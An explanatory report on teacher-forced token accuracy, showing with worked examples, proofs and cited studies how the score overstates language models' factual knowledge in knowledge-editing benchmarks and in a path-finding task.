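# Teacher-forced token accuracy as a measure of what language models know

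## How language models answer factual questions, and what teacher forcing is

Teacher-forced token accuracy is a score used to test whether a language model holds a fact. Researchers give the model a question and its correct answer, and check at each position in the answer whether the model would predict the correct next word from the question and the correct words before it. The score is the share of positions where it would. It is most common in knowledge editing, which tries to change single facts inside a trained model without training it again. The score takes little computation, and nobody has to read any answers. But the model is given most of the answer during the test, and how much that matters depends on how language models produce text.

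### Writing an answer one token at a time

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary $V$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual formal description, in which the model is a function $G$ that takes a sequence of tokens $x = [x_1, \dots, x_T]$ and returns the probability of each token in $V$ coming next. Because the model outputs only these probabilities, generating text also requires a rule for choosing a token. The simplest is greedy decoding, which adds the most probable token to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

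Take the question "Where does Watts Humphrey work?", which comes from Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* Their desired answer is "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". (It is an answer they want to put into a model, so nothing here depends on where Humphrey really worked.) Pretend that each word is one token; real vocabularies cut some words into pieces. With made-up probabilities, greedy decoding goes like this:

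1. The model receives the question and returns a distribution: 0.30 for "Massachusetts", 0.20 for "Harvard", and the rest spread thinly over the other tokens. "Massachusetts" has the highest probability, so it becomes the first token of the answer.
2. The model receives the question followed by "Massachusetts" and returns a new distribution. "Institute" comes out on top.
3. Two more rounds add "of" and "Technology".
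4. After "Technology" the most probable token is a special one that marks the end of the text, and the loop stops.

Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, write one round of this loop as $\bar f(X) = X \,\|\, f(X)$, where $f(X)$ is the top-ranked next token after the text $X$ and $\|$ joins that token to the end of the text. The model generates an answer by applying $\bar f$ repeatedly. In practice, the loop ends when the end marker appears or the text reaches a maximum length.

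Each token the model chooses becomes part of the input for the next choice. If "Harvard" had been slightly more probable at step 1, the model would have continued from "Harvard", and "Institute of Technology" would probably never have appeared. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes how small errors at one step can compound over the following steps.

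### Teacher forcing, in training and in testing

In teacher forcing, the model receives the correct preceding tokens at each position instead of its own earlier predictions. A common analogy is an exam in which each part builds on the result of the previous one. An early mistake could carry through to the final answer, so the teacher marks each part and then gives the student the correct result to use in the next.

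Teacher forcing comes from the training of recurrent neural networks, an older design in which a network's output feeds back into it as input. The usual reference is Williams and Zipser (1989), *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*. They define it as replacing a unit's actual output with the correct value, the "teacher signal", in the network's subsequent computation (definition reprinted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?*). They describe the practice as already frequent, and the name is at least slightly older than their paper, since Pearlmutter (1988) mentions teacher forcing in *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, a report dated 31 December 1988.

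Today's language models still learn this way. Cen and colleagues write the training objective as

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}} \sum_{j} \log p_\theta\left(y^j \mid x, y^{<j}\right)$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $y$ is the text that should follow it, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make this sum as large as possible. The teacher forcing sits in the term $y^{<j}$, the tokens before position $j$, which come from the dataset and never from the model.

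Teacher forcing works well with transformers, the type of network behind current language models, because they process all the tokens of a text in parallel, and the prediction at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. One can therefore feed in the question and the whole answer at once without revealing the token to be predicted. For example, the prediction for the token after "Massachusetts" cannot draw on "Institute", even though "Institute" is part of the input. A single pass gives a prediction for every position, whereas free generation needs one pass after another.

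The forward pass that computes the training objective can also be used for testing. It gives the model's top-ranked token at each position, and the share of these tokens that match the reference answer (the string that the dataset records as correct) is the accuracy. Yang and colleagues define their training loss as the share of next tokens that a model gets wrong when given correct prefixes, which is one minus this accuracy. They distinguish it from what they call end-to-end evaluation, where the model continues from its own output and only the final token matters.

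The table below compares the two procedures for an imagined model that ranks "Harvard" first after the Humphrey question. The reference answer is again "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

| Position | Greedy decoding: text after the question | Top token | Teacher forcing: text after the question | Top token | Reference token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (nothing) | Harvard | (nothing) | Harvard | Massachusetts |
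| 2 | Harvard | University | Massachusetts | Institute | Institute |
| 3 | Harvard University | (end marker) | Massachusetts Institute | of | of |
| 4 | (stopped) | | Massachusetts Institute of | Technology | Technology |

Given the question, this model generates the wrong answer, "Harvard University". Under teacher forcing, it gets three of the four tokens right. The two procedures produce the same token in the first row, where the inputs are identical, but their outputs differ as soon as the correct token replaces the model's own. Teacher forcing also doesn't test whether the model would have stopped in the right place, because the reference answer fixes the number of positions.

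### What counts as knowing a fact

Whether three out of four is too generous depends on what we mean by knowledge. Meng and colleagues represent a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in the city of, Seattle). A reasonable working definition is that a model knows the fact if it produces the right object *because of* the subject and relation in the question. Any correct wording of the object counts, so "MIT" is as good as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". The causal condition is harder to meet, since a model can produce the right words for other reasons.

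Meng and colleagues ran a rough test of whether a model's answers depend on the subject of the statement. They ran GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on 1,000 factual statements, then again after adding random noise to the tokens of the subject's name. The probability of the correct object fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single internal state in a middle layer, at the last token of the name, recovered up to 8.7 points. So the model's answers depended on the subject. This is weaker evidence of knowledge than it may seem, because the noise hides both who the subject is and what the name sounds like.

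A model can also make a good guess from the sound of a name. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's ‘Factual’ Predictions* (2022) gives the example of answering "Rome" when asked where someone with an Italian name was born. A good model should ideally guess this way if the person's birthplace never appeared in its training data, but the guess will be right for some people and wrong for others with equally Italian names. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) separates ordinary text continuation, where no fact is involved, from three ways of completing a fact: guesswork without confidence, confident prediction that relies on a heuristic, and exact recall, where the model is confident and uses no heuristic. This report counts only exact recall as knowledge.

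A model may also have learned only to produce a string, without linking it to the subject of the question. Meng and colleagues used several methods to edit GPT-2 XL so that it would falsely give medicine as Pierre Curie's field. After one of these edits, the model wrote that Curie "wrote medicine medicine medicine medicine", and it also gave medicine as the field of Robert Millikan, a physicist the edit was not about. With a different prompt, it again described Curie as the discoverer of polonium. The edit had made the word more probable but had hardly tied it to Curie, which Meng and colleagues call regurgitation.

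Under a looser definition of knowledge, a model can know a fact it almost never writes, as long as it ranks the right answer above wrong ones when given them all as candidates. Tests that supply the answer are more acceptable under this definition. But the ranking must still depend on the question, so a lucky guess or a stray string doesn't count as knowledge here either.

### Knowledge editing and its two main datasets

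Most of the evidence on teacher-forced scores comes from knowledge editing. An editor is a method that tries to change a trained model's answer for a fact $(s, r, o)$ from $o$ to a new object $o^*$. Meng and colleagues' method, ROME, rewrites weights in one middle layer; other methods fine-tune the model or train a second network to predict the weight changes. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, list the measures researchers use to evaluate editors. Edit success, also called reliability or efficacy, is how often the edited model gives the new answer. Knowledge preservation, also called locality or specificity, is how far its answers to unrelated questions stay the same. Another measure is whether the model still gives the new answer when the question is reworded. Editing is useful for studying teacher-forced scores because researchers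 choose the fact and can ask the same questions before and after the change.

ZsRE, one of the two standard datasets, was originally built to train systems that extract facts from text. Levy, Seo and colleagues introduced it in *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017). They paid crowdworkers to write question templates such as "What did x do for a living?", ended up with 1,192 templates for 120 relations, and filled in names from Wikidata to get more than 30 million examples. Each question came with a sentence, and a system had to find the answer in that sentence or report that it was not there, so it did not need to know the answer beforehand. Researchers who study model editing dropped the sentence and kept the question and answer. Meng and colleagues used 10,000 records, each with a fact to insert, a paraphrase of it and one unrelated fact. The facts to insert differ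 between versions of the dataset. Those in Meng and colleagues' records are true, whereas *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (2025) describes plausible alternative answers sampled from the top predictions of a smaller language model.

Inserting a true or plausible answer is an easy test of model editing, because the unedited model may already rank that answer highly. Meng and colleagues therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records in which the fact to insert is false and starts out less probable than the true one. In a record printed by Pohl and colleagues, the composer Leonardo Balada worked in Pittsburgh, and the edit changes the city to Paris. The record also includes a question about a neighbouring subject, Carlo Rovelli, for whom the answer should remain "Pittsburgh". The standard CounterFact score compares the probabilities of the old and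 new answers, while the standard ZsRE score checks the answer token by token. Both rely on teacher forcing, because a model can assign a probability to a given answer of several tokens only by processing that answer.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) show how much the usual editing test differs from ordinary question answering. The editing test gives the model only the question, feeds in the reference answer during prediction, cuts the output off at the length of that answer, and scores the share of matching tokens. In their alternative, the question comes with some context such as task instructions, the model continues from its own tokens until it reaches a natural stop, and a second language model judges the result. They found that the editing test greatly overstates how well editing works. An inflated score could still carry information, because a model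 that knows where Humphrey works should do well under teacher forcing. But a model that does not know may also do well, so a high score may not show that the model knows the answer.

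## How the score is calculated, and how it relates to greedy decoding

Let $q$ be a question and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ the tokens of its reference answer. At each position $t$, the model receives the question and the reference tokens before $t$. Define

$$a_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_t \text{ is the most probable next token given } q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

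Teacher-forced token accuracy is the mean of these values:

$$A = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} a_t$$

The score depends only on whether the reference token is ranked first. A reference token with a probability of 0.3 counts as correct if every other token has a lower probability, while one with a probability of 0.45 counts as incorrect if another token has 0.46.

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, give an example that makes a convenient test case. Asked "Who is the president of Mexico?", a small model answered with a former president, Enrique Peña Nieto, and they edited it to answer "Andrés Manuel López Obrador", who held the office at the time. Pretend again that each word is one token, and imagine three models that each miss one of the four:

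| Model | What it gets wrong | $a_1, a_2, a_3, a_4$ | Score | What greedy decoding writes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | ranks "Enrique" above "Andrés" | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | Enrique Peña Nieto |
| B | ranks "López" above "Manuel" after "Andrés" | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | Andrés López Obrador |
| C | ranks "Portillo" above "Obrador" at the end | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | Andrés Manuel López Portillo |

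Models A, B and C all score 0.75, although A outputs the wrong president's name, B outputs the right president's name in a shorter form, and C outputs a made-up name that no Mexican president has had.

### A perfect score and greedy decoding

A score of exactly 1 is much more informative, because every $a_t$ is 1 if and only if the first $n$ tokens that greedy decoding produces are the reference answer.

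To prove this, let $g_1, g_2, \dots$ be the tokens that greedy decoding produces, and assume that no two tokens ever tie for the highest probability.

- Suppose every $a_t$ is 1. At the first position both procedures have the same input, the question alone, so $g_1 = y_1$. Now suppose the first $t-1$ greedy tokens agree with the reference. Then greedy decoding has the same input at position $t$ as the teacher-forced test, and because $a_t = 1$ it picks $y_t$. By induction, it writes all $n$ reference tokens.
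- Conversely, suppose greedy decoding writes $y_1, \dots, y_n$. At each position its input was $q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$ and its most probable token was $y_t$. That is the definition of $a_t = 1$.

A strict version of the score, $S$, is 1 if every $a_t$ is 1 and 0 otherwise. It gives the same result as generating $n$ tokens greedily and checking for an exact match with the reference. Teacher forcing doesn't change the result because, as long as the model makes no mistakes, the reference tokens it receives are the ones it would have generated.

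The harm comes from averaging. Let $k$ be the first position where the model misses. Greedy decoding writes $y_1, \dots, y_{k-1}$ and then departs from the reference, while the averaged score is

$$A = \frac{k-1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=k+1}^{n} a_t$$

The term $(k-1)/n$ is the share of the reference answer that the model would have written before its first mistake. The sum is credit for tokens that the model predicted only because the test had corrected that mistake. Model C's 0.75 comes entirely from before the mistake, and Model A's comes entirely from after it. *The Mirage of Model Editing* illustrates the usual editing test with a case like Model A's. Asked who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy", the model should answer "BC Jean and Toby Gad". It gets "BC" and "and" wrong but predicts "Jean", "Toby" and "Gad", so it scores 3/5. When it generates its own answer, it writes "Beyoncé is the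 writer".

For a single answer, $A$ is never below $S$, and the two are equal only if the model gets all the tokens right or none. There is therefore no gap for a one-token answer, but for longer answers the gap can be nearly the whole score. When Liu and colleagues tested an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ZsRE questions, its teacher-forced token accuracy was 38.5%, but it got every token right on only 0.2% of the questions. The 0.2% understates what the model knows, since a chat model often words a correct answer differently from the reference answer. Still, almost all of the 38.5% comes from answers that were only partly right.

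The inequality holds only against exact match, and a more lenient test of generated text can give a higher score than $A$. Pohl and colleagues also had models generate 20 tokens and counted an answer as correct if the target string appeared anywhere in the output. Unedited GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, scored 0.200 on CounterFact with this test and 0.095 on token accuracy.

### The test stops where the reference stops

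The equivalence covers only the first $n$ tokens, because the test ends at position $n$ regardless of what the model would have generated next. The test therefore supplies the length of the reference answer as well as its tokens.

The score can miss errors that come after the reference answer. Yang and colleagues edited a model to answer "April 1st" to the question "When does April Fools' Day end at noon?", and it then wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Since the output begins with the reference answer, every $a_t$ is 1, and both the token accuracy and the strict score are perfect.

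One fix is to add an end marker to the reference as token $y_{n+1}$. The strict score then requires the model to write the reference answer and stop, which is exact match in the full sense. However, models can end an answer in several ways. Yang and colleagues accept a full stop, a line break or the end-of-text marker. A test that accepts only the end-of-text marker would penalise a model for finishing its sentence with a full stop. A second problem affects only the averaged score, in which the end marker counts as another token. A model that gets a one-token answer wrong, but predicts the end marker when given the right one, now scores 0.5 instead of 0.

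### Variants of the score

Papers calculate "token accuracy" in different ways. Pohl and colleagues average within each answer first, so every question has equal weight. Liu and colleagues report the share of correct tokens in the whole dataset. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.metrics.nlp*, from a library for training models, likewise keeps running counts of correct tokens and all tokens. Pooling tokens this way gives a nine-token answer nine times the weight of a one-token answer.

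Suppose a model gets a one-token answer right and predicts three tokens correctly in a nine-token answer. Averaging by answer gives $(1 + 1/3)/2 \approx 0.67$, and pooling the tokens gives $4/10 = 0.40$. Exact match is 0.50, so the pooled score can fall below exact match, which the per-answer average never does. More often, pooling should raise the score, because long answers have more of the easy later tokens.

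The score also depends on the model's vocabulary. If Model A's vocabulary split "Obrador" into two tokens and the model predicted both, it would get four tokens out of five and its score would rise from 0.75 to 0.80, though it would still write "Enrique Peña Nieto". An answer of $n$ tokens with a single miss scores $(n-1)/n$, which is 0 for one token, 0.5 for two and 0.9 for ten. Two models that know the same things can therefore score differently if their vocabularies differ. Many vocabularies also have separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it, so if the test joins question and answer with the wrong spacing for the model, the first reference token may be one the model would almost never predict.

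Other researchers use a strict score instead of an average. Liu and colleagues call it sample accuracy and define it in two ways. In one passage, every reference token must rank first, and in another, the model must generate exactly the reference string. Because of the equivalence above, these definitions differ only in how they treat stopping.

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) uses a finer measure, the reciprocal rank of the first reference token. If "Andrés" ranks second for Model A, the model scores 1/2 instead of 0. The model is given no part of the answer before it predicts this token, but the measure cannot distinguish two answers that begin with the same token. The paper reports similar patterns when it averages the reciprocal rank over the first five tokens.

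The standard CounterFact test works with the probability of a whole answer,

$$P(y \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and an edit succeeds if the new answer has a higher probability than the old one. For questions about unrelated facts, success means the reverse. Neither candidate has to rank first at any position. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison once with the product of the token probabilities and once with their average, and the choice can decide the winner when the candidates differ in length. A two-token answer with probability 0.5 at each token has a product of 0.25, so it loses to a one-token answer with probability 0.3. On the average it wins, 0.5 to 0.3.

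The choice of metric can change which editor looks best. Pohl and colleagues tested four editors on GPT-J with CounterFact, inserting 16 facts at a time. MEMIT, a method that spreads its changes over several layers, ranked first in the comparison of candidates (0.866) but last on token accuracy (0.312). It was apparently better at making the new answer more probable than the old one than at making it the most probable answer of all.

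### How editing research came to use the averaged score

The early papers on knowledge editing defined success by whole answers. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) proposed measures of edit success, knowledge preservation and accuracy on reworded questions, all of which compare complete predictions. For question answering, they used beam search to look for the model's most probable answer. Beam search keeps several partial answers at each step, where greedy decoding keeps one. Before any editing, their model had an exact match rate of 22.1%.

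Beam search and greedy decoding can produce different answers. Suppose Model A gives "Enrique" a probability of 0.41 and "Andrés" 0.32, but gives the rest of the name a higher probability after "Andrés" than after "Enrique". The probabilities of the full answers might then be 0.26 for "Enrique Peña Nieto" and 0.27 for "Andrés Manuel López Obrador". Greedy decoding would produce "Enrique Peña Nieto", but beam search could find the more probable "Andrés Manuel López Obrador". A whole-answer test with beam search therefore differs slightly from the strict score, though neither gives partial credit.

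Mitchell and colleagues, who introduced the editor MEND, also defined edit success on whole answers:

$$ES = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_y p_{\theta_e}(y \mid x) = y'\}\,\right]$$

Here $\theta_e$ is the edited parameters, $x$ is the edited question or a rewording of it, and $y'$ is the desired answer. The average is over questions, not tokens. Their results fit this definition. In one experiment, the desired answer was a ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage, and De Cao and colleagues' editor scored 0.00 and 0.01 on the two models tested. An average over tokens would probably not be this low on ordinary prose, because even an unedited model guesses some of the next words correctly.

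Teacher forcing does appear in Mitchell and colleagues' paper, but for knowledge preservation. They wanted to know how far an edit shifts the model's distribution over answers to an unrelated question. Summing over all possible answers would take too much computation, so they fed in the reference answer and averaged the shift over its tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \mathrm{KL}\left(p_{\theta}(\cdot \mid x, y^{<i}) \,\|\, p_{\theta_e}(\cdot \mid x, y^{<i})\right)$$

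KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the model with an earlier version of itself, so tokens that are easy to predict do not count as knowledge. Teacher forcing was used to save compute.

Yang and colleagues traced the use of teacher forcing to measure edit success through the code that researchers released with their papers. The ZsRE test in the code for ROME, Meng and colleagues' editor, puts the tokens of the target answer into the model's input. So does the code for IKE, a 2023 method that edits by placing examples in the prompt. Yang and colleagues say later papers inherited this way of testing unintentionally. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* describes EasyEdit as a framework that packages the released code and settings of earlier methods. This shared software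 also tested with teacher forcing, which helped the practice spread. Since Yang and colleagues' work, EasyEdit has offered their form of free generation as an alternative.

The MEMIT paper, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), belongs to the same line of work. Liu and colleagues cite it for both common tests of knowledge preservation: checking whether the reference tokens rank first, and comparing two candidates. By 2025, Pohl and colleagues were describing the average over answer tokens simply as how ZsRE is scored.

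Researchers still use the score. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues compared ten editors on ZsRE and reported teacher-forced token accuracy, which ranged from 36.7% to 48.0%, as one measure of preservation. They included it to criticise it, but also because it is what the field reports. Sample accuracy for the same editors ranged from 0.1% to 10.0%. They note that researchers rarely use sample accuracy, and suggest that the low scores may be the reason.

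### The case for the score

Teacher forcing needs only one pass per answer, which saves a lot of computation when researchers test thousands of facts after every change to a model. The result also doesn't depend on decoding settings, such as the length of the generated text, which Pohl and colleagues describe as critical. A model may need room to reach its answer, but longer text is more likely to contain the target string by accident. Teacher forcing doesn't require a grader either, whereas Yang and colleagues needed GPT-4o-mini to judge free answers.

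The fixed length is defensible because a researcher who wants to know whether an edit put a fact into the weights may not care if the model keeps going after the answer. Stopping is a separate skill, and models without chat training are often bad at it. This defense is weaker when the model goes on to contradict its answer than when it only repeats it.

None of these points favours the average over the strict score, however. The strict score comes from the same single pass, needs no decoding settings or grader, and has the same fixed length. What the average adds is sensitivity. If the model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the expected average is $p$ but the probability of a fully correct answer is $p^n$:

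| Accuracy per token, $p$ | All correct, 4 tokens | All correct, 10 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

If a weak model's per-token accuracy rises from 0.5 to 0.7, its exact-match score on ten-token answers barely changes. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that scoring is often the reason some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. In their arithmetic example, steady improvement per digit looks like a jump when only a fully correct answer counts. Their smoother measure counted the edits needed to turn the model's own output into the right answer, which gives partial credit without teacher forcing.

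The argument also depends on all tokens being about equally hard, which is closer to true for the digits of a sum than for the words of a name. Suppose a model gets the first token of a four-token answer right with probability 0.3 and each later token, given the ones before it, with probability 0.95. If an edit raises the first probability to 0.6 and changes nothing else, the expected average rises from 0.79 to 0.86, while the chance of a fully correct answer doubles from 0.26 to 0.51. For answers like this, the strict score is more sensitive than the average because most of the tokens being averaged were already likely to be correct.

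## How the first words of an answer give away the rest

Most multi-token answers contain one or two tokens that are hard to predict and several that are easy once the hard ones are given. Teacher forcing gives the model the hard tokens, which is the main reason it can score well on a fact it does not know.

The chain rule of probability shows where the help comes in. The log-probability that a model assigns to a whole answer is a sum with one term per token:

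$$\log p(y \mid q) = \log p(y_1 \mid q) + \sum_{t=2}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid q, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The first term depends only on the question. In every later term, the model is also given the correct earlier tokens, which can be enough to predict the next one. Liu and colleagues, who write out the same sum, call this part "something like the inner-answer probability". Their example is the answer to the Humphrey question. If "Institute of Technology" often follows "Massachusetts" in the training data, a model given "Massachusetts" will probably continue with those words whatever the question was.

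Suppose a model has not learned where Humphrey works. It assigns "Massachusetts" a probability of 0.02, then assigns 0.90, 0.99 and 0.98 to the next three tokens. The probability of the whole answer is about 0.017, and the first token accounts for 97% of its logarithm. Token accuracy weights all four tokens equally, so the model scores 0.75 for getting the last three right.

The question still matters a little, because it has to suggest a university. After "Where was she born?", the most likely token to follow "Massachusetts" is probably a full stop, and after a question about a surgeon's employer it might be "General", as in Massachusetts General Hospital. But the question doesn't have to be about Humphrey. The last three words would be just as easy to predict if it named another academic.

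### Longer answers score higher

Let $a$ be the probability that a model gets the first token right, and $b$ the probability that it gets each later token right when given the correct ones before it. The expected score on an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$A = \frac{a + (n-1)\,b}{n} = b - \frac{b-a}{n}$$

Suppose accuracy is $a = 0.05$ on the first token and $b = 0.95$ on each later token. Teacher-forced accuracy on a four-token answer then averages 0.725. Greedy decoding gets the full answer right at most 5% of the time, because the first token must be right. If the errors are independent, the figure is 4.3%.

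| Tokens in the answer | Expected score | Full answer right (independent errors) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.041 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.039 |
| 7 | 0.82 | 0.037 |
| 8 | 0.84 | 0.035 |

One-token answers don't show this effect because no tokens follow the first. Adding a second token raises teacher-forced token accuracy from 0.05 to 0.50. As answers get longer, it rises towards 0.95, while the share of fully correct answers slowly falls.

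The longer the answer, the less the score depends on knowing the fact. If the model learned every fact in the dataset, raising $a$ from 0.05 to 0.95, the score would rise by $0.9/n$, which is 0.90 for one-token answers but only 0.23 for four tokens and 0.11 for eight. Scores on datasets with different answer lengths are therefore hard to compare. The score also depends on how researchers average it. If half the answers have one token and half have four, the ignorant model gets 0.39 when researchers average within each answer first, and 0.59 when they pool all the tokens.

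Estimating whole-answer accuracy from the token accuracy of 0.725, as if all four tokens were equally hard, gives $0.725^4 \approx 0.28$, more than six times the true figure of 0.043. If errors are independent, this kind of estimate is never too low, because the product of $n$ probabilities cannot exceed their mean raised to the $n$th power.

### Which token carries the fact

How close $b$ comes to 0.95 depends on the kind of answer. Names of institutions are among the worst cases, since they consist largely of stock phrases. Titles are similar and often longer. If the reference answer is "For Whom the Bell Tolls" and the model would have named another Hemingway novel, it may miss only "For" and score 0.8 (again treating each word as a token).

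How much a person's first name gives away depends on the name. Liu and colleagues print a ZsRE question about who played Desmond Doss's father in the film *Hacksaw Ridge*, to which the answer is "Hugo Weaving". A model that is given the question and "Hugo" can predict "Weaving" if it knows that there is an actor called Hugo Weaving, even if it doesn't know that he was in this film. "John" would give away much less, because many actors have that name.

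The first words of a date mostly don't give away the rest. In "14 March 1879", the day doesn't help a model predict the month, and neither helps it predict the year. But if the tokenizer splits the year into single digits, the "1" is nearly certain and the "8" requires only a rough idea of the period, so a model can get two of the four digits right without knowing the year.

Rare names have the opposite problem to short answers, because vocabularies often split them into many pieces. Suppose "Dostoevsky" becomes "D", "osto", "ev" and "sky". A model trained on text that often includes the name will complete it after the second piece, so the score mostly measures spelling. A model may not be able to spell a very obscure name, and then the later pieces are also hard to predict and inflate the score less.

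The informative token is usually the first, but not always. Suppose the correct answer is "University of Cambridge" and the model would answer "University of Oxford". It gets "University" and "of" right, misses "Cambridge", and scores 2/3. Teacher forcing doesn't help the model here, because the reference tokens before "Cambridge" are the ones it would have written anyway. Those tokens are easy to predict because many universities have names that begin this way. A check on the first token alone would miss the mistake. Some answers have two informative tokens. In "University of California, Los Angeles" they are "California" and "Los", and "Angeles" is easy to predict after "Los".

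The same problem affects comparisons between two candidate answers. In Liu and colleagues' example, Humphrey's old employer is the Illinois Institute of Technology, where Mike also works. After the edit, the model should still give a higher probability to "Illinois Institute of Technology" than to "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" as Mike's employer. Suppose it gives "Illinois" 0.05 and "Massachusetts" 0.04, but gives "Institute" only 0.5 after "Illinois" and 0.9 after "Massachusetts". If the remaining words are near certain, the full answers have probabilities of 0.025 and 0.036, so the Massachusetts answer scores higher. Liu and colleagues treat this as a bias towards fluent answers. It isn't obviously an error, since the rest of the probability after "Illinois" may belong to other employers in Illinois, but the result can depend on how common a phrase is.

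### A path-finding task with one hard token

With real facts, it is difficult to tell how much the prediction of a later token depends on the question and how much on the earlier tokens of the answer. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed an artificial task that separates the two. The model receives a graph with several branches of equal length leaving a central node, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one branch.

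For example, let the branches be 10 → 31 → 6 → 15 and 10 → 4 → 27 → 8. The prompt lists the six edges in random order, then gives the start, 10, and the goal, 15. The correct answer is 10, 31, 6, 15. The easy way to find it is to work backwards from 15. The only edge into 15 comes from 6, and the only edge into 6 comes from 31, so the first step must be to 31.

Under teacher forcing, the model never needs to do this for the later nodes. When it has to predict 6, it has already been given 31, and only one edge leaves 31, so it can look that edge up in the list and ignore the goal. Only the first step is hard, because two edges leave 10.

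Bachmann and Nagarajan drew the node labels at random from 0 to 99, trained on 200,000 graphs, and tested on new graphs of the same shape. They used a small transformer trained from scratch, the pretrained GPT-2 Large, and Mamba, a recurrent model that is not a transformer. On graphs with up to ten branches, all three wrote the correct path about as often as if they had picked a branch at random.

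To find out what the models had learned, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave each one a random neighbour of the central node as the first step and let it continue. With up to ten branches, GPT-2 Large followed the chosen branch to its end at least 99.7% of the time, even though the branch often led to the wrong goal. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues.

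These results imply a token accuracy. If there are $d$ branches with $m$ nodes each after the centre, the model gets the first node right with probability $1/d$ and the other $m-1$ nearly always, so

$$A \approx \frac{1/d + (m-1)}{m}$$

| Branches | Nodes after the centre | Correct paths written by GPT-2 Large | Implied token accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 4 | 48.9% | 87.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 19.4% | 80.0% |
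| 10 | 4 | 10.3% | 77.5% |
| 2 | 19 | 49.2% | 97.4% |

In the last row, a model that cannot choose between two branches would score 97.4%.

No task could make the score more misleading than this. If a share $s$ of the answers is fully right and every other answer misses at least one of its $m$ tokens, then $A \le 1 - (1-s)/m$, which rearranges to

$$s \ge 1 - m(1-A)$$

If a model scores 0.80 on four-token answers, at least 20% of its answers must be fully right, which is roughly the share the models got fully right with five branches. At a score of 0.75 or below, it is possible that none of the answers are fully right.

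The shortcut also did damage during training. Once a model can look up the later nodes, they no longer teach it to search backwards, and only the first node is left to do so. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this is too little to learn from. When they trained GPT-2 Large to predict nothing but the first node on graphs with five branches, it got 18.9% right. The task itself was within its reach, however. It wrote 99.6% of paths correctly when trained to write them from the goal to the centre, and 99.0% when dummy tokens replaced the revealed path during training. (The second change did not help the small transformer or Mamba on these graphs.)

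They suspect a weaker form of the cheat in arithmetic, where leading digits give some information about later ones. The sum of two random single digits ends in 0 with probability 0.1, but with probability 0.2 if its tens digit is 1.

Bachmann and Nagarajan leave open whether training on ordinary text causes the same failure. Either way, the scoring problem arises with any model that is bad at starting an answer but good at continuing one. The path-finding models look up the next node in the prompt, whereas a language model completes "Massachusetts" from phrases it learned in training.

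Later work has confirmed the failure and found more ways to avoid it. In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) got accuracies of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05 with 2, 5 and 20 branches, again matching random choice. When they inserted a piece of the later path before the first step in some training examples, all three accuracies rose to 1.00. With longer branches, accuracy stayed at about 0.50 in ordinary generation but reached 0.91 when the model first wrote out its own intermediate goal.

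*On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary models with diffusion models, which start from a fully masked answer and can fill in the masked tokens in any order. With five branches, the ordinary models stayed at about 20% exact match, while most diffusion designs came close to 100%, although some training runs failed. In one successful run that the paper shows, the model filled in the path backwards from the goal.

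It is still unclear whether the standard method must always fail. According to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), ordinary transformers can represent a solution, but whether they can learn it through teacher forcing was an open question. Results also depend on the amount of data. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses the original 200,000 graphs and attributes some methods' better results elsewhere to new graphs in every training batch.

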